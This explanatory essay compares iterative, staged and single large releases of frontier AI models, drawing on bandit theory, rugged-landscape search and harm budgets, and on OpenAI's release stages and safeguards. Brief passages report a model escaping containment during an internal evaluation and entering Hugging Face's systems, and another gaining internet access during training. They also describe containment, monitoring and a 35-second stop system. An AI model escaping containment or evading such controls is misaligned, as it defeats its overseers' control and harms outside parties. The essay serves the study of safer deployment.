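# Iterative, staged and single large releases of frontier AI models: which finds safer configurations?

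## Ways of releasing a model, and what counts as finding a safer one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. To release one, a developer must decide who may use it, how soon, and with what protections. These decisions affect safety because nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose model will do once millions of people use it. Some faults appear only in use, so every release is partly an experiment on its users.

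A developer can release a model in three broad ways. In a *single large release*, it gives one version to the whole public with no earlier limited release. In a *staged release*, it releases one model or family of models in steps, to wider groups or in larger sizes. In *iterative deployment*, it releases a series of versions, changing each in light of the one before.

### One invented model, released three ways

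Heron, a hypothetical chat model, sometimes recommends a dangerous dose when a user asks about medicines indirectly. Its developer has not noticed this fault.

If the developer chooses a single large release, all its customers get the faulty model, Heron, on 1 February, before the developer learns of the fault from their complaints.

In a staged release, a thousand doctors and researchers get Heron in February, a hundred thousand paying customers get it in March, and everyone else gets it in May. The doctors may well find the fault while it endangers few people. But if the developer only widens access on schedule and doesn't change the model, the whole public still gets the fault in May.

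Under iterative deployment, the developer releases Heron 1 to everyone in February. It reads the complaints, retrains the model on corrected answers and releases Heron 2 in April. In June it adds a filter for questions about doses and releases Heron 3. The fault shrinks each time, but the whole public is exposed to every version.

Staging changes who has access to a model, while iteration changes the model itself. A developer can do both, by fixing Heron after the doctors' trial and again after the paying customers' trial. A single large release involves neither. People easily confuse staging with iteration, because a developer that finds a fault in a small trial will normally want to fix it before continuing the release. But evidence that one of them works is not evidence that the other does.

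Published accounts differ on what triggers the next stage of a staged release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described release over a predetermined period, with pauses for work such as watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. The standard example is OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, tied wider access to evidence, with the developer expanding access as tests and small-scale use give more reason to think the model is safe. If access widens on a fixed schedule regardless of what early users find, their experience doesn't protect later users. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's effects in society takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years, so a stage that lasts a few days may do little except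 delay the release.

### Configurations, and the search among them

The *configuration* of a released AI system is everything about it that affects its safety: the trained model, its safeguards, who may use it and how the developer monitors it. Two services that run the same model can differ greatly in safety if only one blocks requests for malicious software.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) makes a similar division. The company relies on alignment (training the model to behave as its developer intends), sandboxing (limits on the files, tools and networks the model can reach), safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. A developer can also set who may use the system. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), noted that OpenAI reserves some strong capabilities in cyber defence and the life sciences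 for specialists it has vetted.

How much these surroundings matter depends on the model. In *Path to Astra*, in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra, if given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks with no step-by-step human guidance. The company therefore required stronger safeguards for Astra than for any earlier model. A filter that was good enough for Heron might be far too weak for Astra, so it makes little sense to judge the safety of a filter or a model on its own.

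A developer that releases one configuration after another is in effect searching among all the configurations it could build. Each release is a trial, and the feedback is what the developer then learns from complaints, monitoring, outside researchers or newspapers. *Step size* is how much one release differs from the one before in capability, safeguards or access. Small steps make it easier to tell which change caused which effect, but a developer that takes only small steps needs more releases to make the same overall change, and it may never reach a good configuration that is very different from its present one.

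At every step the developer also has to choose between *exploration*, trying options whose value is unknown, and *exploitation*, using the best option known so far. For example, keeping Heron 3 in service is exploitation, while swapping its filter for an untried method that might be much better or much worse is exploration.

The comparison with a search is imperfect. In a textbook search, the options don't change while the searcher tries them, and a bad trial wastes only a little time. A new frontier model can usually do more than its predecessor, so its developer changes the risks and the safeguards at once, and lessons from the old model may not hold for the new one. A bad release also harms users and bystanders, who did not choose to take part in the search.

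Iteration does not require public release either. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, described safety engineering as a loop in which engineers assess a product's risks, choose measures against them, perhaps alter the product, and assess the risks again. They continue this after the product has reached the market. A developer can repeat the loop many times in private, so the case for iterative deployment has to rest on what developers can learn only from outside use. Shevlane and colleagues pointed to users who find new applications or new ways of prompting, and to settings in which a model interacts with other AI systems. They added that developers often update a model after release, which leaves the earlier test results out of date.

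### Two yardsticks

The best way to release models in search of a safer configuration depends on how the search is judged. The *quality of the result* is how safe the final configuration is. The *harm of the search* is the total harm done by all the configurations tried along the way. A developer can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

This example uses Heron again, with made-up figures for one year. The *misbehaviour rate* is the number of replies per 100,000 in real use that break a stated rule, such as the rule against recommending dangerous doses. Heron gives 100 million replies a quarter. In one plan, the developer tests for longer in-house, then releases a single version with a rate of 20 and leaves it unchanged. In another, the developer releases an earlier version with a rate of 60 and replaces it every quarter, which lowers the rate to 35, then 15, then 5.

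| Plan | Rate of each version (per 100,000) | Rule-breaking replies in the year | Rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version for everyone | 20 | 80,000 | 20 |
| Four versions, each for everyone | 60, 35, 15, 5 | 115,000 | 5 |
| Four versions, the first three for a small group only | 60, 35, 15, 5 | 20,950 | 5 |

Releasing four public versions leaves the developer with a final rate of rule-breaking replies that is a quarter of the single release's, but it produces 44% more of those replies along the way. If each plan's final version stays in service, the single release adds 20,000 rule-breaking replies per further quarter and the iterated plan adds 5,000, so the iterated plan has the lower total after a little over two more quarters. If a successor replaces Heron before then, the iterated plan's total remains higher.

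The bottom row combines iteration with staging. Each of the first three versions gives only a million replies, to a small group, and 1,100 of those replies break the rule. The fourth version gives the remaining 397 million. This plan beats the single release on both measures, which explains much of its appeal, but it assumes that the developer learns as much from the small group as it would from the whole public. That is a fair assumption for a common fault, since even a rate of 15 produces 150 examples in a million replies. Small trials help limit the number of replies that break the rule, but they can also miss rare faults. Suppose Heron also has a grave fault that appears once in ten million replies. A trial of a million replies has roughly a one in ten chance of showing it even once, whereas a quarter of full public use would show it about ten times.

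Another weakness of counting replies is that it treats every breach as equally serious. Gipiškis and colleagues defined risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. By that measure, one reply that helps somebody build a weapon could outweigh all the wrong doses in the Heron example.

### How a frontier model reaches the public at the end of 2026

OpenAI divides a model's development and release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. *Internal deployment* means use by the developer's own staff, before or without a public release. 日本時事新聞 reported that both the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Outside testers, selected partners and, in the United States, government agencies often get access after staff but before general release.

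During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without a connection to the internet. It believes developers cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so at this point it depends mostly on containment and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. A developer that turns back at this stage loses time and money, with very little effect on the public.

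In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a model in training had gained limited access to the internet. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of this kind.

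The search for a safer configuration can harm outsiders even during research, before any of them has access to the model. In July, a model in an internal security evaluation escaped its containment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

**Internal deployment.** Staff next use the model in their ordinary work, outside the containment. There it can reach the internet, the company's chat channels, its source code and its infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. Before this step, the company tests whether the model evades security restrictions, and replays recorded sessions from its coding tool, Codex, to see how the new model tends to behave. It also installs the same filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public, 日本時事新聞 reported. Staff therefore test a configuration close to the one customers will get, but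 they don't represent customers well because they are few, expert and presumably not trying to do harm.

A developer can also turn back at this point. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused staff access to a model built for very long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards, then restored limited access, completing a round of iteration without a public release. However, the rules for this stage are looser than for the next one. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers models that the company has deployed externally, but only some internal use.

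**Outside testers and partners.** OpenAI also has third parties test its most capable models before release. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it said that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

The US government joined the sequence in June 2026, when President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to devise a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also had to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for cooperation with developers. Tech Times' *Trump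 AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the framework lets companies give national security agencies early access to such models within a 30-day window. Agencies may not use the framework to set up licensing or preclearance, according to GovCIO Media.

On paper, then, government testers can find and report a fault, but the developer decides whether to stop. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nonetheless called the result a de facto licensing system and found it unclear which models it covers. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November the administration declined to hand over key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information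 on AI Testing Framework*. While this information is withheld, outsiders cannot judge whether the government's window has made any release safer or has only delayed it.

**General release.** The number and variety of users jump, and some try to make the model cause harm. OpenAI publishes its test results, blocks dangerous requests as they arrive, and investigates misuse afterwards. By comparing many accounts, it can find patterns of misuse that aren't visible in any single conversation.

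How fully a developer can reverse a release depends on what it has handed over. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can revoke access or carry out a *rollback*, withdrawing the release and returning to the earlier version. Rollback is impossible once users have downloaded the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. Solaiman observed that developers can hardly track misuse of a downloaded model and that its users can more easily disable the safety controls. A developer can also lose the ability to roll back by accident, as when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its maker, Stability AI, first offered it as a hosted service. Even a quick rollback only prevents further harm and does not recall malicious software that the model has already written.

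OpenAI itself decides whether to go forward or back. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model at the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. This makes sense if some trials are too dangerous to run even on a small scale. Shevlane and colleagues warned that even a restricted and scaled-back deployment of a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model could pose an extreme risk.

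OpenAI saw its pause of internal access as support for iterative deployment, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The broader claim is that releasing in small steps makes later systems safer. This holds only if use reveals faults that testing would have missed and the corrections still work in the next, more capable model. The public benefits overall only if the harm done by the intermediate versions is smaller than the harm avoided at the end.

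## How many trials a search needs: results from mathematical models

A developer choosing among configurations of unknown safety faces a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, which are nicknamed "one-armed bandits". A gambler can choose among several machines that pay out at different average rates, and can learn the rates only by playing. Playing a poor machine wastes coins, but a gambler who stops trying other machines too early may never find the best one.

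Mathematicians judge a strategy by its *regret*, the total amount by which it falls short of always playing the best machine. In a search for a safer AI model, the machines are configurations, each play is one user, and regret is the extra harm done during the search when some users get a configuration other than the safest one available. It doesn't measure how safe the configuration chosen at the end is.

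March (1991) argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that organisations tend to explore too little. Exploiting a familiar method brings benefits sooner, more surely and closer to the people who chose it, so an organisation that learns from its results gradually does more of it. Practice then improves the familiar method, which makes the alternatives look less attractive. A developer that has spent two years tuning a filter knows that the next patch will probably help a little, while a different safeguard will probably start out worse, even if it would be better after two years of the same work. Organisations that explore too little settle into what March called "suboptimal stable equilibria". Organisations that only explore also do badly, because they spend effort on experiments and never get good at anything.

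### Learning in batches

In the basic bandit problem, the gambler sees the result of each play before choosing the next. Medical researchers can't do this because they would have to wait months for each patient's result, so they treat patients in groups and use the results from one group to plan the next. A group of trials whose results arrive together is a *batch*. Model releases also come in batches, because a great many people use a version before its developer has learned enough to change it. A single large release is one batch, so what the developer learns from it comes too late to help the people in that batch.

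In *Batched Bandit Problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) calculated how much a searcher choosing between two options loses by having only a few batches. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) extended the result to any number of options in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*. Both papers used a simple strategy in which the searcher divides each batch except the last equally among the remaining options, then drops any option that has done clearly worse than another. Everyone in the last batch gets the option with the best average so far, because there is no later batch in which to use the results of more exploration.

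With T users and M batches, the worst-case regret grows as T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). The worst case is when the difference between the options is the size that makes regret largest. One unit of regret is roughly the loss when one user gets a very bad option instead of a very good one. The table gives the worst-case regret for a million users, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Batches | Power of T | Worst-case regret | Users served by the end of each batch |
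|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000; 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 |
| Unlimited | 1/2 | 1,000 | The searcher can adapt after every user |

The figure for two batches comes from balancing two possible losses. Suppose a developer tries two configurations on n users and then gives everyone else the one that did better. If the configurations differ greatly, the trial itself can lose about n units. If they differ only slightly, the trial loses little, but chance variation hides differences smaller than about 1/√n, so the developer may pick the wrong one and lose up to 1/√n on each of the million users. A bigger trial increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two are equal at n = 10,000, since 1,000,000/√10,000 is also 10,000.

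With three batches, the developer can begin with only 2,700 users, which is enough to detect a large difference. The developer can then use the middle batch of about 136,000 to look for smaller ones.

Most of the gain comes from the first few chances to adapt. A second batch cuts the worst-case regret by 99%. A third removes almost three quarters of what remains, but going from four batches to unlimited adaptation lowers regret by only another 600 units. The number of batches needed to nearly match unlimited adaptation grows extremely slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of users, T, so squaring T from a million to a trillion adds only about one batch. Gao and colleagues also proved that no strategy can do substantially better, even one that decides when to end each batch based on the results so far.

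Simulations gave similar results. Gao and colleagues simulated 50,000 trials on three options, one with an average reward of 0.6 and two with 0.5. A strategy using four batches performed nearly as well as a standard method that adapts after every trial. Perchet and colleagues compared their five-batch strategy with an established method that used about 50 batches. Their strategy had lower regret when the noise was normally distributed and there were between 10,000 and 40,000 trials. They also considered a medical study that measured infections six months after treatment. The study would take a year and a half with their strategy and up to 28 years with the older method.

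The size of the batches matters as much as their number. Perchet and colleagues found that equal batches do badly, because too many people get a poor option before anyone has learned anything. With four equal batches, the first includes 250,000 of the million users, and the worst-case regret is about that large instead of 1,600. Releasing four versions of Heron to the whole public, each for a quarter of the year, is a search with equal batches. The bandit results therefore favour combining iteration with staging, starting with a very small group and expanding quickly.

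These results also support comparing several configurations side by side. The strategy behind the table tries every option in the first batch. A developer that gives all its users the same version learns about only one option per batch, so it needs more releases than the table shows.

The value of later batches depends on how much the options differ. In the worst case, the options are so similar that telling them apart takes many trials. If the best option leads by a clear margin, the regret is roughly T to the power 1/M, divided by that margin. With a million users, the numerator is 1,000 for two batches, 100 for three, 32 for four and 10 for six. The first chance to adapt still reduces regret the most, but a fifth or sixth is worth more than the table suggests.

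### Assumptions behind the figures

These results assume that the harm to each user is bounded and that total harm is the sum over all users. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, such as wrong answers about train times, but not for very rare and severe faults, which small trials easily miss. When harm is bounded, missing a rare fault matters little because the fault hardly changes the average. But if one occurrence could kill thousands of people, the average over a small batch is almost useless as a guide.

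Perchet and colleagues tested their strategy on rewards with more extreme values than the theory allows, and it did better than the strategy it was compared with. Averaging over a large group dampens the effect of extreme results, but this only helps when those results occur in the trial.

The models also assume that losses are recoverable, so a bad first batch harms the people in it but leaves the searcher free to choose any option for the next batch. A release that does lasting damage, or that the developer can't withdraw, breaks this assumption.

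These results also assume that the options stay the same throughout the search. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) also covers the case where the reward from each option can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next. Regret is then measured against the best single option in hindsight, and it is at least of the order of the number of users divided by the number of batches. For a million users and four batches, this is about 250,000, compared with 1,600 when the options stay the same. A developer with two options would need about 700 batches to match a searcher that adapts after every user.

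The safety of a released model changes over time because attackers find new methods and users adjust to each release. It doesn't usually change in the way that is worst for the developer, so the regret probably lies between these extremes. However, the case for having only three or four opportunities to adapt is much weaker when the risks change quickly.

The row for one batch also understates how well a single large release performs, because it describes a searcher that knows nothing about its options. A real developer tests its model before release, which is like running an extra batch that reaches no members of the public. A single large release can therefore do well, except against faults that appear only in use.

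### Safeguards that affect one another

A bandit strategy tries every option, which is impossible when there are too many. Three safeguards that can each be on or off give eight configurations, but thirty give more than a billion. One alternative is to start with any configuration, change one safeguard at a time, and keep each change that helps.

Whether a series of small improvements leads to the best configuration depends on how much the safeguards interact. Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, modelled organisations whose features affect one another's value. Each combination of features is like a place on a map, and its performance is the height of the ground there. If each feature contributes independently, the map has a single peak, and anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach it. Interactions make the landscape *rugged*, with many separate peaks, so someone who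 only walks uphill stops at the top of the nearest hill, which may not be the highest.

Suppose Heron's developer has three safeguards. A filter blocks messages containing certain drug names. A questioning step makes Heron ask for the patient's age and weight before suggesting a dose. A checker compares the suggested dose with a published table for that age and weight. The harm scores below are invented. Lower is better, so the developer is looking for the lowest point on the map. The three digits stand for the filter, the questions and the checker, in that order, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

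| Configuration | Safeguards switched on | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | None | 10 |
| 100 | Filter | 8 |
| 010 | Questions | 11 |
| 001 | Checker | 12 |
| 110 | Filter and questions | 9 |
| 101 | Filter and checker | 9 |
| 011 | Questions and checker | 3 |
| 111 | All three | 9 |

The questions alone make things slightly worse, because users trust a dose more when it seems personal. The checker alone is worse still, because without the patient's details it changes doses that were right. The two work well together because the questions give the checker the details it needs. Adding the filter undoes this, because users misspell blocked drug names to get past it, and the checker can't find those spellings in its table.

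The developer starts with no safeguards and a score of 10. Of the three single changes, only adding the filter helps, so the developer moves to configuration 100, which scores 8. From there, adding the questions or the checker would worsen the score to 9, and removing the filter would return it to 10, so the developer stops. The best configuration scores 3 and is two changes from the start, but the developer would have had to make both at once to reach it.

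If the developer always makes the best single change available, it reaches the score of 3 from four of the eight possible starting points and gets stuck at 8 from the other four. Levinthal likewise found that an organisation's founding form has a lasting effect on its later form, because the starting position influences which peak it finds. A developer that began with the filter could spend years improving it without discovering that removing it would be better.

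One option is for the developer to take a larger step and change two safeguards together. With three safeguards there are only three pairs to try, but with thirty there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Large steps are therefore practical only if the developer has some idea of which safeguards to change together. For example, an engineer who understood why the checker fails on its own would soon think of adding the questions.

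The developer could also switch on the questions first, temporarily accept a worse score of 11, and then add the checker. A rule that every public release must be safer than the last would forbid this route. Testing the intermediate version in-house or on a small group would limit the damage, provided the test reflects what the public would experience.

Parallel searches from different starting points also help. If two teams each start from one of the eight configurations at random, the chance that at least one finds the best configuration is 75%. With three teams, it is almost 88%. But the teams must stay independent for long enough, because a team that copies the current leader gives up its own starting point.

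March found a similar effect in a simulation of how organisations learn. Fifty people held beliefs about 30 facts, and the organisation had an official set of beliefs. The people adopted the official beliefs over time, while the official beliefs moved towards those of the better-informed people. March repeated each simulation 80 times. When people adopted the official beliefs slowly, the organisation ended up with more accurate beliefs, because it could still learn from people who disagreed. A mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed.

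When learning is slow, everyone acts on worse information in the meantime. March's result concerns the quality of the final outcome, but a developer could lose more from harm during the search than it gains at the end. The result is also about internal variety, which a developer can often preserve without releasing a dangerous version to the public.

Levinthal found that organisations with tightly connected parts often fail when their environment changes, and that the survivors tend to have made a successful large reorientation. Organisations with loosely connected parts can adapt through local adjustments. For a developer, this suggests making small changes when safeguards are largely independent, and occasional large ones when they depend heavily on each other.

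### How far to move from what is known

The rugged landscape model shows how small steps can fail, but gives little guidance on how large a step should be. Economists have studied this question with models in which similar choices tend to have similar results. *Learning in a Correlated World* (Bardhi and Callander, 2026) surveys this work. In the usual version, the choices lie along a line and their results follow a *Brownian motion*, a continuous but jagged random path. Each trial reveals the height of the path at one point and gives a fairly good estimate of the height nearby, but a worse one further away.

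Callander (2011), in *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error*, worked out the best choice in each period for a series of searchers who learn from earlier searchers' choices and results. Wong (2025), in *Forward-looking experimentation of correlated alternatives*, noted that these searchers are short-sighted, meaning they care about the result of their own trial and ignore how much it will teach others.

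A similar calculation shows how this affects step size. Suppose Heron scores 10 on a scale where 0 is the right level of caution, positive scores are too permissive and negative scores are too strict. Each unit of tightening lowers the score by 2 points on average, with a variance of v. The developer wants to minimise the expected square of the next version's score, so that large errors in either direction count heavily. After a step of x units, that expected square is (10 − 2x)² + vx, which is smallest when x = 5 − v/8.

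A short-sighted searcher should take smaller steps when the effects are less predictable. If they are quite predictable, with v = 4, the best step is 4.5 units, almost the whole distance. If v = 36, it is only half a unit. If v is 40 or more, the developer should stay where it is, even though it knows that Heron is much too permissive.

Searchers can stick with a poor option for a long time. In *Searching for Good Policies*, Callander (2011) modeled government policymaking as trial and error. Policymakers in the model often found good policies but could also get stuck with arbitrarily bad ones. In *The Risk of Failure* (2019), Callander and Matouschek found a related problem among searchers who dislike risk. Those with poor results chose not to experiment, so they never learned what they needed to improve, and the gap between good and bad performers grew over time. A developer with a poor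 safety record might stick to minor patches because it fears another public failure.

The advice changes for a searcher that expects to keep learning. Wong studied one that explores steadily outwards from the options it knows and can always return to the best one so far. It should turn back only when the new options are worse than the best one by a certain amount. Until then, it should explore faster as results get worse, to get past the bad options quickly. Greater uncertainty makes this searcher explore more, because it can keep good discoveries and abandon bad ones.

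So uncertainty discourages the short-sighted developer in the Heron example and encourages Wong's far-sighted searcher. This is partly because the Heron calculation penalises large errors more heavily. Wong's searcher also counts the value of what later versions can learn and is able to go back, both of which matter for AI releases. Wong's result supports bold exploration if a developer can return to a safe version before the new one does much harm, but going faster when results get worse is dangerous if the harm continues after a rollback.

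Even in the simplified problem, the best strategy for a far-sighted searcher with related options is a largely open question, according to Bardhi and Callander, as Morozov (2026) noted in *Space Exploration*. Wong's solution covers a searcher that moves outwards without jumping over untried options. Morozov tested how people search in a laboratory game with 100 positions, each hiding a prize of up to a dollar. Neighbouring prizes could differ only by a limited amount, so opening one position also narrowed the range of possible prizes nearby. Players paid a fixed fee for each position they opened and kept the best prize they found. The fee was the same for good and bad positions, whereas the harm from trying a configuration in a public release depends on how bad it turns out to be.

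A developer may not know enough to estimate the probability of surprises. Kellogg Insight's *The Goldilocks Approach to Searching for Something New* describes a model by Suraj Malladi and colleagues for this situation. The searcher works out the worst case consistent with what it has learned so far, picks a trial that hedges against it, and repeats until it reaches a group of similarly good options. This seems closer to how a cautious developer would think about a new capability than a calculation that assumes a known variance.

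### Testing in parallel or in sequence

The remaining choice is whether to try several configurations at once or one after another. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001) studied this choice for engineers designing a product in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*. Testing in parallel is faster, but testing in sequence takes fewer tests because the engineers can stop as soon as they find a design that works. They assumed that one of the candidates is the right one and that testing a candidate shows for certain whether it is. Under these assumptions, the engineers should test the most promising candidates first, in batches whose size depends on the cost of a test compared with the cost of waiting for its result.

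Suppose one of eight equally promising candidates is the right one. Testing all eight at once takes eight tests and one round of waiting. Testing them one at a time takes an average of 4.5 tests and 4.5 rounds. If a test costs as much as a round of waiting, Loch and colleagues' solution is to test four, then three, then the last one, stopping once the right one is found. This takes an average of about 5.6 tests and 1.6 rounds.

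| Plan | Test costs 1, waiting costs 1 | Test costs 10, waiting costs 1 | Test costs 1, waiting costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight at once | 9 | 81 | 18 |
| Four, then three, then one | 7.25 | 57.9 | 21.9 |
| One at a time | 9 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

The case for testing in sequence rather than in parallel is stronger when tests are expensive and weaker when results are slow. When new technology made chemical compounds cheap to produce and test, drug companies went from testing perhaps five or ten in each round to testing hundreds or thousands in parallel.

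Public trials of a powerful model can be expensive and can harm users and bystanders, which favours trying one configuration at a time. But some effects on society take months or years to study, which favours trying several at once. A developer in a commercial race bears most of the losses from waiting, while the public bears much of the harm from each test, so the developer will tend to run more trials at once than the public would choose. March made the general point that what is good for an organisation may not be good for the society around it.

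Real tests are also imperfect, because laboratory conditions differ from real use. According to the published abstract of *Parallel and Sequential Testing*, this makes parallel testing less attractive. A 1999 manuscript of the same study concluded the opposite, on the grounds that engineers learn less between rounds from poor tests, which weakens the main advantage of sequential testing. The published version takes precedence, but the reversal suggests that the answer depends on how one models an imperfect test.

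Loch and colleagues also showed that a search needs far fewer trials when engineers can test the parts of a design separately. In an example they borrowed from Herbert Simon, a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which gives 100^10 combinations. A burglar who can only try the handle would have to go through about half of them. But if each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. The expected cost of testing grows more slowly than the number of parts when the parts are independent, but exponentially when every part affects every other.

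This advantage largely disappears if even one important function depends on all the parts, because the engineers then have to test the parts together. Safety is usually such a function. Heron's filter, questions and checker might each pass their own tests, but all three together would still be three times as harmful as the best pair. Logging which safeguard was responsible for each bad reply would provide feedback much like the click of the faulty safe, but this feedback can mislead when safeguards interact. If the developer had tried the checker on its own, the log would have attributed the extra wrong doses to it, and the developer would probably have discarded the checker even though it was half of the best solution.

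## Models in which a release can do lasting harm

### How long a trial takes to show a rare harm

A trial of a model can reveal a harm only if the harm happens during the trial and somebody notices it. If the harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that it never occurs in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Conversations in the trial | Chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 100,000 | Chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 10 million |
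|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 30 million | Almost 100% | 95% |

If a harm occurs with probability p in each conversation, a developer needs about 3/p conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations, that is about 30 million conversations.

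By the same rule, if the harm does not occur in a trial of n conversations, the developer can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. After 100,000 conversations without the harm, the true rate could still be about one in 33,000, which would mean about 3,000 occurrences in the next 100 million conversations.

These figures assume that the developer notices every case. If it notices only one in ten, it needs 300 million conversations instead of 30 million. The figures also assume that trial users resemble the public. If the harm requires a user who wants to poison somebody, a trial with a thousand doctors may never reveal it, however long it runs. The developer can try to raise p by paying testers to attack the model. If these testers provoke the harm a thousand times as often as ordinary users, 30,000 of their conversations are as likely to reveal it as 30 million ordinary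 ones.

A developer can reasonably wait for the first case of harm before responding if it can repair that harm. If it can't, responding then would be too late, so it has to decide beforehand how much risk each stage of the release may carry.

### Setting a budget for harm

Software companies often give an update to a small share of their users first. Apple's App Store, for example, offers a seven-day phased release on a fixed schedule. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, designed an algorithm that instead sets the size of each stage based on the results so far.

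The company first chooses a budget, the most harm it will accept from the whole release. Harm means how much worse users fare with the new version than they would have with the old one. The company can't observe the same user with both versions at once, so at every stage it keeps some randomly chosen users on the old version for comparison.

The company then decides how high a chance of exceeding the budget it will accept. Li and colleagues call this chance the risk of ruin. Suppose the company accepts 5% and plans five stages. If each stage has the same chance Δ of causing ruin, the release avoids ruin in all five stages with probability (1 − Δ)^5. Setting this equal to 0.95 gives Δ ≈ 1.02% per stage.

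Before each stage, the algorithm uses the company's initial beliefs and the results so far to estimate the new version's average effect and how uncertain that estimate is. It then solves a quadratic equation to find the largest group that keeps the chance of ruin within that stage's 1% limit. If no group is small enough, nobody gets the new version at that stage. The group never exceeds half the users, because an even split gives the clearest comparison.

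Suppose Heron's developer has a budget of 500 units of harm, with 500 users at each stage, and knows almost nothing about the new version. With the settings from Li and colleagues' simulations, the first group can have only 15 users. If they do no worse than the comparison group, the second group can have 245. If they do worse by an average of 5 units each, the second group can have 57.

The second group still has people in it after such a bad result because the algorithm is designed to expand as fast as the budget allows. It will keep using the budget on a bad version, even though the developer by then has good reason to think the new version is harmful. A developer concerned with safety would need a separate rule for abandoning a version.

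The company can also save part of the budget for later stages. Li and colleagues simulated an update that was harmful at first and became helpful later, as might happen if engineers kept improving it. Saving some of the budget made the release faster, because more was left when the update became helpful. They also looked at a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. Staff had chosen the stages without a specific budget, but their schedule roughly matched what the algorithm would have chosen if it had saved some of its budget.

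In simulations of ten-stage releases with an allowed risk of 5%, the actual risk of ruin was about 1.2%, even when outcomes were more extreme than the algorithm assumes. But the algorithm failed to control the risk when the new version's effect got worse from stage to stage, because it sizes each group based on the results from earlier groups. An AI model's effect can easily worsen in this way, for example if attackers find and share a way around its safeguards.

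The algorithm has two other weaknesses when harm can be severe. It assumes that the version one user receives doesn't affect anyone else, so it would miss the harm if somebody in the trial group used the model to attack people outside the group. It also relies on averages, which reveal almost nothing about a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations but would use up the whole budget in a single occurrence.

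### How risk adds up over many releases

Dividing an allowed risk among releases works only if the developer can keep each release within its share. Suppose each of twenty releases has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable failure. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^20, or 82%, so the total risk is 18%. If the chance halves with each release, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the total risk stays below 2% however many releases there are.

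A single large release with a 10% chance of irrecoverable failure would be safer than the first series but five times as dangerous as the second. So iterative deployment, even in small steps, reduces this kind of risk only if the developer learns enough from each release to make the next one much safer.

Li and colleagues give a rule for a release with no planned end, in which the risk allowed at each stage falls with the square of the stage's number. If the total allowed risk is 5%, the first stage gets 3.1%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%. A software company can meet these limits by making its stages smaller, but a frontier developer may not be able to, because a more capable model can do more damage even in a small trial. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and grows by a tenth with every release, the chance of at least one failure in twenty releases is 44%.

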